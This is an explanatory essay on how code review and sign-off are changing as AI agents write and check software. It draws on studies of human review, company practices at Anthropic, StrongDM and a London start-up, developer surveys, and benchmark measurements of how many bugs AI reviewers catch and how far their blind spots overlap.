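# Will Software Engineers Mainly Sign Off on Checks Done by AI?

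## What does it mean to check software, and to sign for it?

Software assurance is the work, including testing, review, analysis and audit, that gives people grounds for believing that software does what it should. Until recently people wrote nearly all the code being checked. Coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and repair code with little step-by-step direction, now write a large part of it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved all the AI-generated code. Human reading has not sped up to match. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents' output.

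AI systems have therefore begun to do the checking as well. That may leave engineers mainly with sign-off, a recorded act in which a named person accepts a result and takes responsibility for it.

### The life of a code change

Suppose an online shop rounds sales tax on each item in a basket, but the tax rule requires rounding once, on the total. Some customers pay a cent too much. An engineer, or a coding agent following the engineer's instructions, changes eleven lines in a private copy of the shop's code and writes a test. The test is a short program that runs a three-item basket through the tax calculation and compares the result with the correct total.

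The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the code that the whole team shares. Colleagues see a "diff", which shows the lines removed and added. Opening the request also starts the automated checks. A server builds the program and runs the new test along with all the old ones, to find out whether the fix has broken anything. Static analysis tools examine the code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as a value that the program uses before anything has set it. These checks are fast and can be repeated for every change, but a test only compares what the program does with what the test's author thinks it should do. If the author has misread the tax rule, the code and the test will probably share the mistake, and the test will pass.

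That is one reason for code review, in which someone or something other than the author examines a change before the team accepts it. At Google, which has published a description of its procedure, the author sends the change to one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author revises and replies, and this repeats until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google asks for three approvals. First, another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable. Second, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Third, someone whom the company has qualified in the programming language confirms that the code follows its conventions. One person often gives all three. An author with the right standing can give the second and third, but someone else must give the first.

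Accepting a pull request into the shared code is called merging. Many teams configure their platform to block a merge until the required checks have passed and the required people have approved it. After the merge, a deployment system copies the new version to the machines that serve customers, either immediately or after a person approves the release. The shop's customers then pay the right tax, unless they run into a defect that everyone missed.

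The last steps before a merge can be very quick. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) traces a typical change at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers that builds credit-analysis software. The change touched 922 lines and had markers suggesting that an AI agent wrote it. After it passed the automated check, a script brought it up to date with the shared code. An engineer's account then approved that final version, the check passed again, and the change was merged 0.7 minutes later.

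### What review is for

Software review was much slower when it began. Michael Fagan came to software at IBM in 1971 from hardware, where a mistake cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he recalls that hardware teams examined designs before production and found many defects that testing had missed. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) applied the same idea to programs. An inspection team had about four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, along with the designer, the coder and a tester. After they had all studied the material, one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased it aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the group looked for errors. They recorded and classified each error but did not stop to work out solutions, because Fagan held that a team works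 best with one objective at a time. A session lasted two hours at most, since people found fewer errors after that. The moderator then made sure that every error had been dealt with, and called for a complete reinspection if the repairs had touched more than 5% of the material.

Inspection done this way could find many errors. In an insurance company's program of 4,439 statements, inspections caught 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing caught another 8 per thousand, and six months of use revealed no more, so inspection found 82% of the known errors. This was one small program by two programmers, reported by the method's inventor, and the figure leaves out any errors that never came to light. Still, it shows what organised human reading could do under good conditions. But a single inspection of systems software took a team of four some 90 to 100 person-hours from start to finish.

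Most companies moved to a lighter kind of review, in which reviewers comment through a tool whenever they have time. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists four goals for this kind of review: finding defects, keeping code to common standards, passing knowledge between colleagues, and keeping the team aware of how the codebase is changing. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft in 2012 why they reviewed code. Finding defects came first for 44%, improving the code, such as its readability and consistency, for 39%, team awareness for 9%, and knowledge transfer for 8%. The last two goals are easy to undervalue, though. Whoever reviews the tax fix learns that the rounding rule exists, and will still know it after the author has left. Google attaches more importance to whether other engineers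 can understand a change than to whether the reviewer catches a bug in it.

Reviewers' comments do not match the ranking. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments and found that 14% concerned defects and 29% concerned code improvements. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 pointed to logic errors, most of them simple, and only 5 to security issues. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, reported similar proportions, with about 15% of comments indicating a possible defect and at least half concerning maintainability.

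The title of that paper claims more than its numbers can support. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the share of comments that concern defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers find. If a reviewer leaves ten comments on a change with one bug, and one of them identifies the bug, only 10% of the comments concern defects, but the reviewer has found 100% of the defects. There is also some evidence that attentive review helps. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) summarizes earlier research on three open-source projects, which found that components had more defects after release when their changes had received little reviewer participation.

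The better support for the claim that reviewers miss deep bugs comes from what reviewers say about understanding the code. Bacchelli and Bird's respondents rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding of a change, and 82% said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, chiefly because it goes deeper. Czerwonka and colleagues similarly found that engineers whose code was reviewed judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time there. A company therefore can't add a human reviewer to any process and expect the same quality of check. An engineer who rarely works in a piece of code is a weak check on it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

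### What an approval can mean

On most platforms an approval is a click on a button, and the person who clicks may mean any of three things by it:

- "I examined this."
- "I judge the examination adequate."
- "I will answer for this."

Approving a change can mean that a person has examined it, that they judge someone else's examination to be good enough, or that they promise to answer for the result. When a colleague reads eleven lines and approves them, all three are usually true, so nobody needs to separate them. The first honestly applies only if the person has done the examination. The second requires knowing what the checker looks for, how often it misses problems, and whether it handles this kind of change badly. The promise requires no knowledge, and its worth depends on whether the person had the authority to refuse and on what happens to them if the result is bad. Most programmers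 would face an awkward meeting, while a licensed engineer can lose their licence.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, distinguish several of these acts by attaching separate labels to a change. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* reserves "Tested-by" for a person who has successfully run the change in some environment. "Reviewed-by" means that a person has reviewed the change technically and knows of no problem that should keep it out, but explicitly does not guarantee that the code will work. "Acked-by" records acceptance, often by the maintainer of the affected code, and may cover only part of a change. "Signed-off-by" certifies only that the signer has the right to pass the code on under an open-source licence, although it sounds like the strongest of the four. A maintainer who relies on other people's labels to merge a change is judging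 that those people examined it adequately, and the labels exist partly to inform that judgement.

Signing without examining the work is older than AI. Fagan recalls that IBM in the early 1970s treated a requirements specification as complete once it had been "signed off", and that signatories often signed because the deadline had come and rarely understood the contents clearly. Farrag and Saber point out that an approval on today's platforms shows that someone with authority performed an action the platform stores as approval, but not what that person understood.

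Coding agents separate the meanings further, as they did at Bashi AI. One engineer there told Manji that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer read the agents' findings, tested them against real data, and decided whether to approve. The agents did most of the examining, and a person judged their work and signed for it. GitHub, where the company keeps its code, recorded this as one ordinary approval. Twice the engineer approved a change on the condition that a misleading figure be fixed, and both times the change was merged without the fix because GitHub has no conditional approval.

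The approvals from the technical lead's account are harder to interpret, because the lead, Manji, ran many agent sessions through a personal GitHub login. Between 3 and 16 October 2026 the company merged 263 changes into its main codebase, not counting routine updates by a bot. Each had an approval from an account other than the author's, as the company's rule required. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and an agent passed them on, so the 71 were not all decided without a human. Manji had left the others to agents, and nobody recorded which were which. Where an agent decided, the record still names Manji, who neither examined nor judged that change but remained responsible for it. Manji expects an auditor to read it as the technical lead's approval all the same.

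### Three versions of the question

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between people who want a human in every review and people who want agents to merge changes alone. The Debian project requires human review of every pull request, while the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code. The prediction that engineers will mainly sign off on checks done by machines falls between these positions, and it could mean three different things.

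Signing off could mean approving each change after a machine has checked it, which fits Pichai's description of Google. Engineers then have more approvals to give as the amount of code grows. Unless they also gain time to read, each approval means less that they examined the code themselves and more that they judge the examination adequate. They may still do some checking at a higher level. At the large software company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, 71% of the developers who answered the question said their reviewing had shifted towards concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. A developer who asks whether the shop should change its tax calculation at all is still checking the change, even without reading the arithmetic.

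In another version, engineers approve only the exceptions and the rules of checking. Monperrus argues for an arrangement like this, in which one agent reviews another's code and people step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set level of risk. Farrag and Saber found a commercial example in Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which documents a feature that approves low-risk pull requests by itself, up to a maximum risk level set by a person. The important signature is then the one on the rule. The tax fix is a tiny change, but it affects what customers pay. Whoever writes the rule decides whether the size of the change or its effect on customers counts, for this fix and every similar one after it. A good rule saves engineers from reading thousands of changes, but a mistake in the rule is repeated across just as many.

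In the narrowest version, engineers sign only where the law or a customer requires a named person to do so. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-stakes cases, including regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. At Bashi AI, the need arose from prospective clients, who wanted to know how the company protected their confidential documents. It prepared for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a firm's controls over its systems and data. The SOC 2 criteria do not prescribe review by a second person, but the company chose to offer such approvals as its evidence and therefore needed named approvers.

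Whether engineers would "mainly" sign off depends on the version. If they approve every change, sign-off could fill much of the working day. If they sign only where someone demands a name, most engineers might sign rarely and spend their time on specification, design or investigating failures. The same fact can also count for one version and against another. For example, a company that lets agents merge routine changes has moved from approving everything towards approving exceptions.

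The people who do this work may also become a profession. Professionalisation here means that an occupation acquires a shared body of knowledge, standards for entry, a code of conduct, and discipline for members who break it. The entry standard may be a licence, which is legal permission to practise, or certification, which is a body's attestation that a person meets a standard. Software engineering's main societies have already published a guide to its body of knowledge and a code of ethics. But in most places anyone an employer trusts may approve code, and no outside body can take that permission away. Sign-off could become the larger part of the job without any of this changing. For example, it could become most of the work of a technical lead at a start-up who neither has nor needs a licence.

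## Who checks the code where AI agents write it?

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, whose Claude models write about 90% of the agent's own code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team decides whether to merge a change. Machines now do most of the reading, and people approve some changes while others merge without human approval.

Wang argues that asking whether a human read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it. The team wants to ration human attention, so that most pull requests merge with at most one human in the loop, without more incidents or reverts (merged changes that someone has to undo). It counts the human approvals and comments on each pull request and measures how long the request waits for a person. It also tracks incidents and reverts,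 because the time saved by reading less code could be lost to fixing problems that reading would have caught. The one human can be the author, whereas Google requires someone other than the author to confirm that the code is correct.

### From an agent's draft to the user's machine

Suppose the online shop's tax fix went through this process. Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent then reads the diff without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the change. Most changes go through at least one round of AI review and repair before anyone asks a human to look.

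Opening the pull request starts a longer set of checks. The tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. A group of agents searches the change for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each reported bug. Bugs that survive the vote appear on the pull request, ranked by severity. A security review runs separately, and an unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to the developer paddo (2026) in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

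Next, a classifier reads the change and assigns it a risk tier, which determines the required checks and whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the tier. paddo lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks. Even small mistakes in these parts can do a lot of harm. A broken updater may be unable to deliver its own repair, and a careless edit to the check configuration could weaken the checks on every later change. The tax fix affects what customers pay, so under a rule like the one for billing, a person would have to approve its eleven lines.

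An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Bashi AI's records had no such separation.

An approved change enters a merge queue, which applies it to the latest shared code and reruns the checks, because two changes that work separately can fail together. New work starts behind a flag, which lets the team turn it off quickly. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users on the latest release, and later those on the stable release. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can fix the fault, switch off the flag or revert the change.

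The team's phrase for ownership is "You land it, you own it", where landing means merging. Whoever merges a change is therefore responsible for it, even when the classifier requires no human approval and nobody has had to review the change or judge the agents' review. That owner may only partly know the surrounding code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

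Engineers on this team approve exceptions, write the rules for checking, and maintain the AI reviewer. paddo reports that the team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer and drops any change to its instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. For a typical code change, that earlier work may matter more than anything a person does on the day it merges.

### What the figures can support

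Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse as volume grew, but weaker evidence about the review process. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total. The revert count also leaves out faults that engineers fixed with a later change or that nobody had noticed yet. Anthropic released several new models during the same months, so the share may have fallen because the agents wrote better code.

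A more dramatic figure often cited alongside these measures something else, the number of changes merged each day. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. Those changes were to the company's main shared repository, which is separate from Claude Code's. Anthropic's chart, which Willison (2026) describes in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic was therefore comparing a monthly average with something close to its highest single day.

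Even the lower number, 17,000 changes a day, would take about 350 people working eight hours a day to read, at ten minutes per change. A company merging at that rate can require a person to click "approve" on every change, but to have each one read carefully, it would have to hire a large staff to do nothing else.

paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in the Claude Code process is itself Claude, so the agents that search for bugs and the agents that vote on them may share blind spots. How much that matters depends on what AI reviewers miss, and the team's revert figures can't settle it.

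### The process as a product

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this arrangement, because it sells a version of it. *Claude Ship*, which it launched in November 2026, has three agents. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward works on failing checks, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other changes, but leaves approving and merging to the team. Claude Approvals applies a policy that the customer writes and keeps with the code. It can approve routine changes where the policy allows, and it holds riskier ones for the people the customer has named. The customer sets how many people must approve each kind of change and whether the author counts as one of them.

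Anthropic suggests that customers start Claude Approvals in an "observe" mode, where it posts its decisions but approves nothing. Once those decisions match the reviewers', Anthropic suggests enforcing them. This is a sensible precaution, though it tests agreement more than correctness. If a team's reviewers have been approving nearly everything without much reading, an agent could easily match them without being any safer.

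Individual developers can try part of the service with the `/ship` command. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the command opens a pull request in the developer's name, reviews it and fixes the problems it accepts as valid. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failed checks, conflicts and comments. It will not commit pending edits to files that set rules, such as instructions for the agents or the AI reviewer, so the developer has to commit those by hand. Osmani tells developers that they remain "the architect of the process", since they define what to build, how to build it and what a change must satisfy before it merges.

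Anthropic is more cautious with customers than with itself in some respects. On the Claude Code team, an open finding from the AI reviewer blocks a merge, but in the customer version, findings neither approve nor block a pull request, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, part of a course for customers, tells them to require approval from a code owner, someone responsible for the code being changed. A customer who follows the course has a person approve every such change. The customer can start making exceptions only after turning on Claude Approvals and writing a policy that lets the agent approve alone.

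Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports Anthropic's warning that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". An engineering director at the telecoms company TELUS, an early customer quoted on the sales page, says the firm keeps a human in the loop, who now spends their time on the changes that need it. A testimonial on a sales page is weak evidence, but it shows what at least one large buyer wants from the product.

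### Banning human review, and requiring it

StrongDM has gone further than Anthropic by banning human review. Newman and colleagues place it with OpenAI among companies that have built agent-driven "factories", which develop software with little or no human involvement. Cate (2026) explains in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* that human review becomes the bottleneck once agents generate the code, so the team validates the code through automation and fixed constraints instead.

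An engineer in such a factory can't truthfully claim to have examined any change, but can still judge whether the automated checks are adequate and take responsibility for the result. StrongDM's policy is therefore an extreme case of writing the rules for checking, with no exceptions that send code to a human reader. If a customer or regulator required a named person's approval, someone would presumably have to sign for the factory as a whole.

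Cate doubts that the model transfers easily. Most teams have an existing codebase in which people and agents both work, much as self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and Cate considers that the harder case. In a more modest experiment, Cate tried to derive an automated check from the habits of a team's strongest reviewers, which a pull request must pass before a person reviews it.

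Newman and colleagues report the opposite policy at two organisations whose output strangers depend on. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, both require human review of every pull request for security and because of the need for human responsibility. For Debian, they cite a 2026 general resolution (a proposal that the project's developers vote on) about the use of language models. For OWASP, they cite a "cheat sheet" on secure coding with AI, which binds only those who choose to adopt it.

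Both policies require a person to approve each change, but neither ensures that the person has time to read it. Reviewers may examine the code properly in a project that receives few changes, but at a company with thousands a day they would be more likely to click approve without reading.

GitHub took a related position in 2025 but put the duty on the author. It told developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, even if an AI wrote it, and that this includes understanding what the code does. A developer who lets an agent repair a pull request for a week would need to go back and understand the repairs to meet that standard. The Claude Code team also makes someone answer for each change under its ownership rule, but it doesn't expect anyone to understand the whole codebase.

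In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced mandatory sign-off by senior engineers, which Amazon denied. If the report was right, Amazon had moved towards having people approve individual changes and had decided that the approver's seniority mattered. Because Amazon disputes the report, however, it is not reliable evidence of where large employers are heading.

Other companies have let agents take over part of the review work. Meta's RADAR system automates the review of low-risk changes, and Newman and colleagues mention it as a way to direct reviewers towards the risky ones. That fits a role in which engineers approve exceptions. They also cite a mid-sized company whose management told engineers to double their output with AI. The review load rose in step with the output, and AI review largely replaced human review. The change there seems to have come more from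 the volume of work than from any theory of who should check code.

### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers what they actually do, rather than relying on company policies. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they did a lot of code review, and then surveyed 2,590 developers there in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Three of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and only about 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers. The results are also self-reported, so they can show how the work feels but not whether the code got better.

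Of the 322 people who answered the question, 71% reported a shift towards higher-level concerns. Some interviewees trusted AI review to clear up small defects and said this let them look at the larger picture with less worry. Others shifted their focus because they had too much code to read and had to choose what to skip.

Of the same people, 56% said they now spend more effort checking whether a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. Some of that effort goes into work that code authors used to do. Interviewees described asking an author why a piece of code was there and learning that the AI had added it and the author had left it in. One said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's code, because a colleague's good record is little reassurance when nobody knows how much of the change they have read.

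Between 242 and 317 respondents answered each question about how problems with code review had changed since AI began helping to write the code. The remaining respondents in each row noticed no change.

| Problem | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
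| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows an improvement, and interviewees thought that AI may have led more authors to include a description. The other rows show how an approval can mean less even when the procedure stays the same. Reviewers must still approve changes, but they have less to go on when a change is larger, its author can't explain it and they are under pressure to hurry. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that many people rubber-stamp pull requests.

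Using AI to review code was already routine at this company. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, and most of those used it at least half the time. Among those who had used it, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviewing and 4% said it had made it worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume.

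This counts against the idea that giving reviewers an AI tool will by itself restore the time they need to read, since the queue can grow faster than the tool speeds up each review. It doesn't show that AI review wastes time, because the developers with the longest queues have the most reason to adopt it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviewing could fill eight hours a day. Overall, 56% of respondents said that keeping up had become more difficult since AI began to help write code, and 22% said that it had become easier.

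Most reviewers at this company had not handed their judgement over to AI. Of those asked how they used AI, 79% used it to understand a change, and 89% of those asked about AI-generated comments said they checked whether these were valid or relevant. However, 23% let AI post its comments automatically and unedited. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. The reviewers' work fits the version in which people approve each change after machines have checked it, but those who worried are already moving from approving the code to approving the AI's account of it.

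Most of those asked (62%) also said that exchanges with authors now felt less like chances to mentor, while 19% disagreed. An interviewee who used to train engineers through review now felt like "a pass through" to the authors' AI models. Respondents were divided over whether review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the codebase (43% said it had, 38% said it had not). Some interviewees were reluctant to fully automate their reviewing because it was how they kept up with what was happening to the product.

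### Supervising before there is anything to sign

Counting approvals misses much of the new work because it happens before a pull request exists. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. They surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Participants reported spending less time on most development tasks, with 82% spending less on writing code, and their work shifted modestly from creating towards verifying. They felt more productive, but their concentration and mental load worsened.

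All the participants already used AI assistants, many were recruited through the researchers' own networks, and the tools of early 2025 could do much less on their own than today's agents. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to late 2026. The category has held up better. The consultancy Thoughtworks uses "middle loop" for a similar layer of supervision, between the inner loop of writing and testing code and the outer loop of delivering it.

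For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners. One, a software architect, estimated that reading an AI-written implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. The architect spent about two thirds of the time refining the specification, because an AI model will build on a weak specification that an experienced engineer would object to. The architect also watched agents work and interrupted them early if they went in the wrong direction. Another interviewee turned recurring review comments into automatic rules that stop the build when code violates them.

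In the job these five interviews describe, sign-off is the last and perhaps the shortest part, though five interviews can't establish how common this is. For the tax fix, the engineer's most valuable contribution might be a sentence in the specification saying that the shop must round once, on the total. That sentence gives the agents a correct rule to test against. Without it, the code, the tests and the AI review may all use the same wrong rule, and the person who approves the change would need to know the tax rule to notice.

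All five practitioners rejected fully autonomous development, but they did not require people to understand all code equally well. The architect said that a short-lived user interface prototype might not need to be understood line by line, but that someone must understand every statement used to move a database to a new structure. Another practitioner wanted engineers to be able to diagnose and reconstruct systems when needed, using logs and diagrams, even if nobody had read all of the code beforehand.

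## How many defects get past the AI reviewer, and how many does a person then catch?

An engineer who signs off on an AI review also signs off on the defects it missed. The number missed depends on the AI reviewer's recall, which is the share of real defects it finds.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, measured recall with CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people confirmed and fixed. Earlier benchmarks mostly compared an AI's comments with those of human reviewers, which penalises the AI for raising a real problem that people overlooked.

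### From the repair back to the mistake

Human reviewers caught half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged, by commenting on the bug, which its author then fixed. The other half were found after merging, when someone reported a fault and a later pull request repaired it. To find the change that had caused the fault, the researchers used the version history to see which pull request had last touched the lines that the repair deleted or altered. In the online shop's case, the repair replaces the lines that round the tax on each item, and the history shows which pull request added those lines. Someone may have touched a line only to tidy it, so the researchers used a language model to filter out cases where the earlier change had not introduced the bug.

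This produced 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, 500 of each kind. The researchers built another 800 from two very large proprietary codebases at one company. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have found with the information available.

In each task, an AI reviewer receives the code as it stood at the time, along with the change, its title and its description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first, and three language models from different developers vote on whether any of the first five describes the known bug.

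On the open-source tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of the bugs and Claude Opus 5, after five more months of model development (February to July 2026), caught 71.9%. Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only after merging. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the best AI reviewer can probably now catch more than 71.9%.

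Recall was up to 25.5% lower on proprietary code (apparently percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper), partly because the two proprietary codebases contained a harder mix of bugs. A reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source tasks from the changed lines alone, but only 22.8% of those in the proprietary tasks. This difference accounts for about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have done better on open-source code because they had seen some of the projects in training, which can't have happened with the private code. Most companies' code is private too, so a team that buys an AI reviewer because of its open-source score should expect lower recall on its own code.

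### Which bugs the AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and configuration. The odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or running the program. Less severe bugs and usability problems escaped more often. So did bugs in pull requests that were themselves bug fixes, like the shop's tax fix, perhaps because the reviewer mostly checks whether the fix works rather than what else it might break.

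The reviewers usually opened the right file even when they missed the bug. Across the six strongest models, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug, 80.2% reported something about that file, and 56.2% identified the bug. Reading and searching took up three quarters of the steps, and running code only 8%.

Some of the models also accepted the author's description of the code when it was wrong. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the code didn't do what its comment and the pull request's description said it was supposed to do, yet every model approved it. This weakness matters more now that agents often write the code, comment and description together, because all three can reflect the same misunderstanding.

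*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on defects that tests had missed. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written repairs to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong repairs at the highest effort setting tested, the lowest share for any model at any setting, and 67% at the lowest effort setting. False alarms were much rarer, with 27 rejections in 315 reviews of correct repairs.

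Those acceptance rates probably overstate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Two of the three authors also work for a company that makes an AI review tool. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume 72% recall at every stage of a process, because the same reviewer will usually catch a smaller share of defects once tests and earlier reviews have removed the easy ones.

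### Why CRBugBench can't rank people against machines

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs in the benchmark, the best agent catches 71.9%, and the two together catch 82.1%. The human score is 50% because the researchers chose 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that had escaped whatever review the change received. If they had chosen 800 and 200, the human score would have been 80%, so the agent's higher score doesn't establish that AI reviewers are now better than people.

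The combined figure, 821 out of 1,000, follows from the same choice. People get credit for all of the first 500, and the agent adds 64.2% of the other 500. Nobody reviewed anything with an agent's help to produce this figure. The researchers also report finding roughly equal numbers of the two kinds, but they had drawn a set number of review comments and a set number of repairs from each project, so that balance isn't a natural rate either.

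The benchmark also leaves out bugs that no person has noticed, some of which an AI might find. And it doesn't penalise an AI reviewer for false alarms, although a person has to read every one.

The results show that people and machines miss different bugs. Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had got past human review, which is a strong reason to use it. But it also missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so there is reason to keep some human review. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can work without human review only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

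### What a second check adds

Suppose a company's code changes contain 1,000 defects and an AI reviewer catches 72% of them. The other 280 are residual defects, which remain after the check. The company can add either a second AI reviewer with the same recall or a person.

| Second check | Share of the 280 it catches | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 280 |
| Second AI that fails independently of the first | 72% | about 78 |
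| Second AI with similar blind spots | 20% | 224 |
| Attentive person with relevant knowledge | 30% | 196 |
| Hurried person | 10% | 252 |

All of these numbers except the 72% are illustrative. If there are *N* defects, the first check has recall *r*, and the second catches a share *c* of what the first one missed, then *N* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*) defects are left. The second reviewer's ordinary recall can be used for *c* only if the two fail independently, so that a miss by the first makes a miss by the second no more likely. The second AI in the third row can have 72% recall on its own if it catches 664 of the 720 defects that the first one caught and only 56 of the 280 that the first one missed.

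A person can therefore catch far fewer defects than the AI and still be a better second reviewer than another AI. Someone who catches 30% of all defects, including 30% of those the first AI missed, removes more of the remaining defects than a second AI that catches 72% of all defects but misses the same ones as the first.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same things?

Engineers have wrongly assumed independence before. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) found that such versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with the same training, language or reference materials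 tend to misread a requirement in the same way. It also cites Hatton's later argument that several versions can still be worth having even though they don't fail independently.

Language models share even more of their background. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the reliability gain they would have had if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote them all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Better models may therefore leave fewer defects but also be less useful as checks on each other.

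These studies concern writing programs and answering questions. The evidence on review is thinner and conflicting. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is also small, and Song, its only author, could not verify the origin of all the same-model records.

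In CRBugBench, extra reviewers added little. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the open-source bugs on average. If three reviewers that good missed bugs independently of one another, together they would catch about 92%. When Yang and colleagues had another agent merge three of the model's reviews into one list, the list contained 60.8% of the bugs, and with five reviews it contained 62.0%. Merging one review from each of three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, caught 59.8%. The merging agent may have thrown out some correct findings, so the reviewers probably miss fewer of the same bugs than these figures suggest. But a company that buys three reviews gets only the findings on the merged list, and in this test three reviews by the same model cost over three times as much as one.

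This bears on paddo's objection that every reviewer in the Claude Code process is Claude. Using another developer's model for one of the reviews would probably help somewhat, but it wouldn't make the reviews independent. The vote in that process can't solve the problem either, because it only removes false alarms from the reported bugs and can't catch a bug that none of the searching agents found. Monperrus concedes that the models that write and review code may share blind spots, and proposes requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree before a change passes. He also wants reviewers trained to report when they are uncertain.

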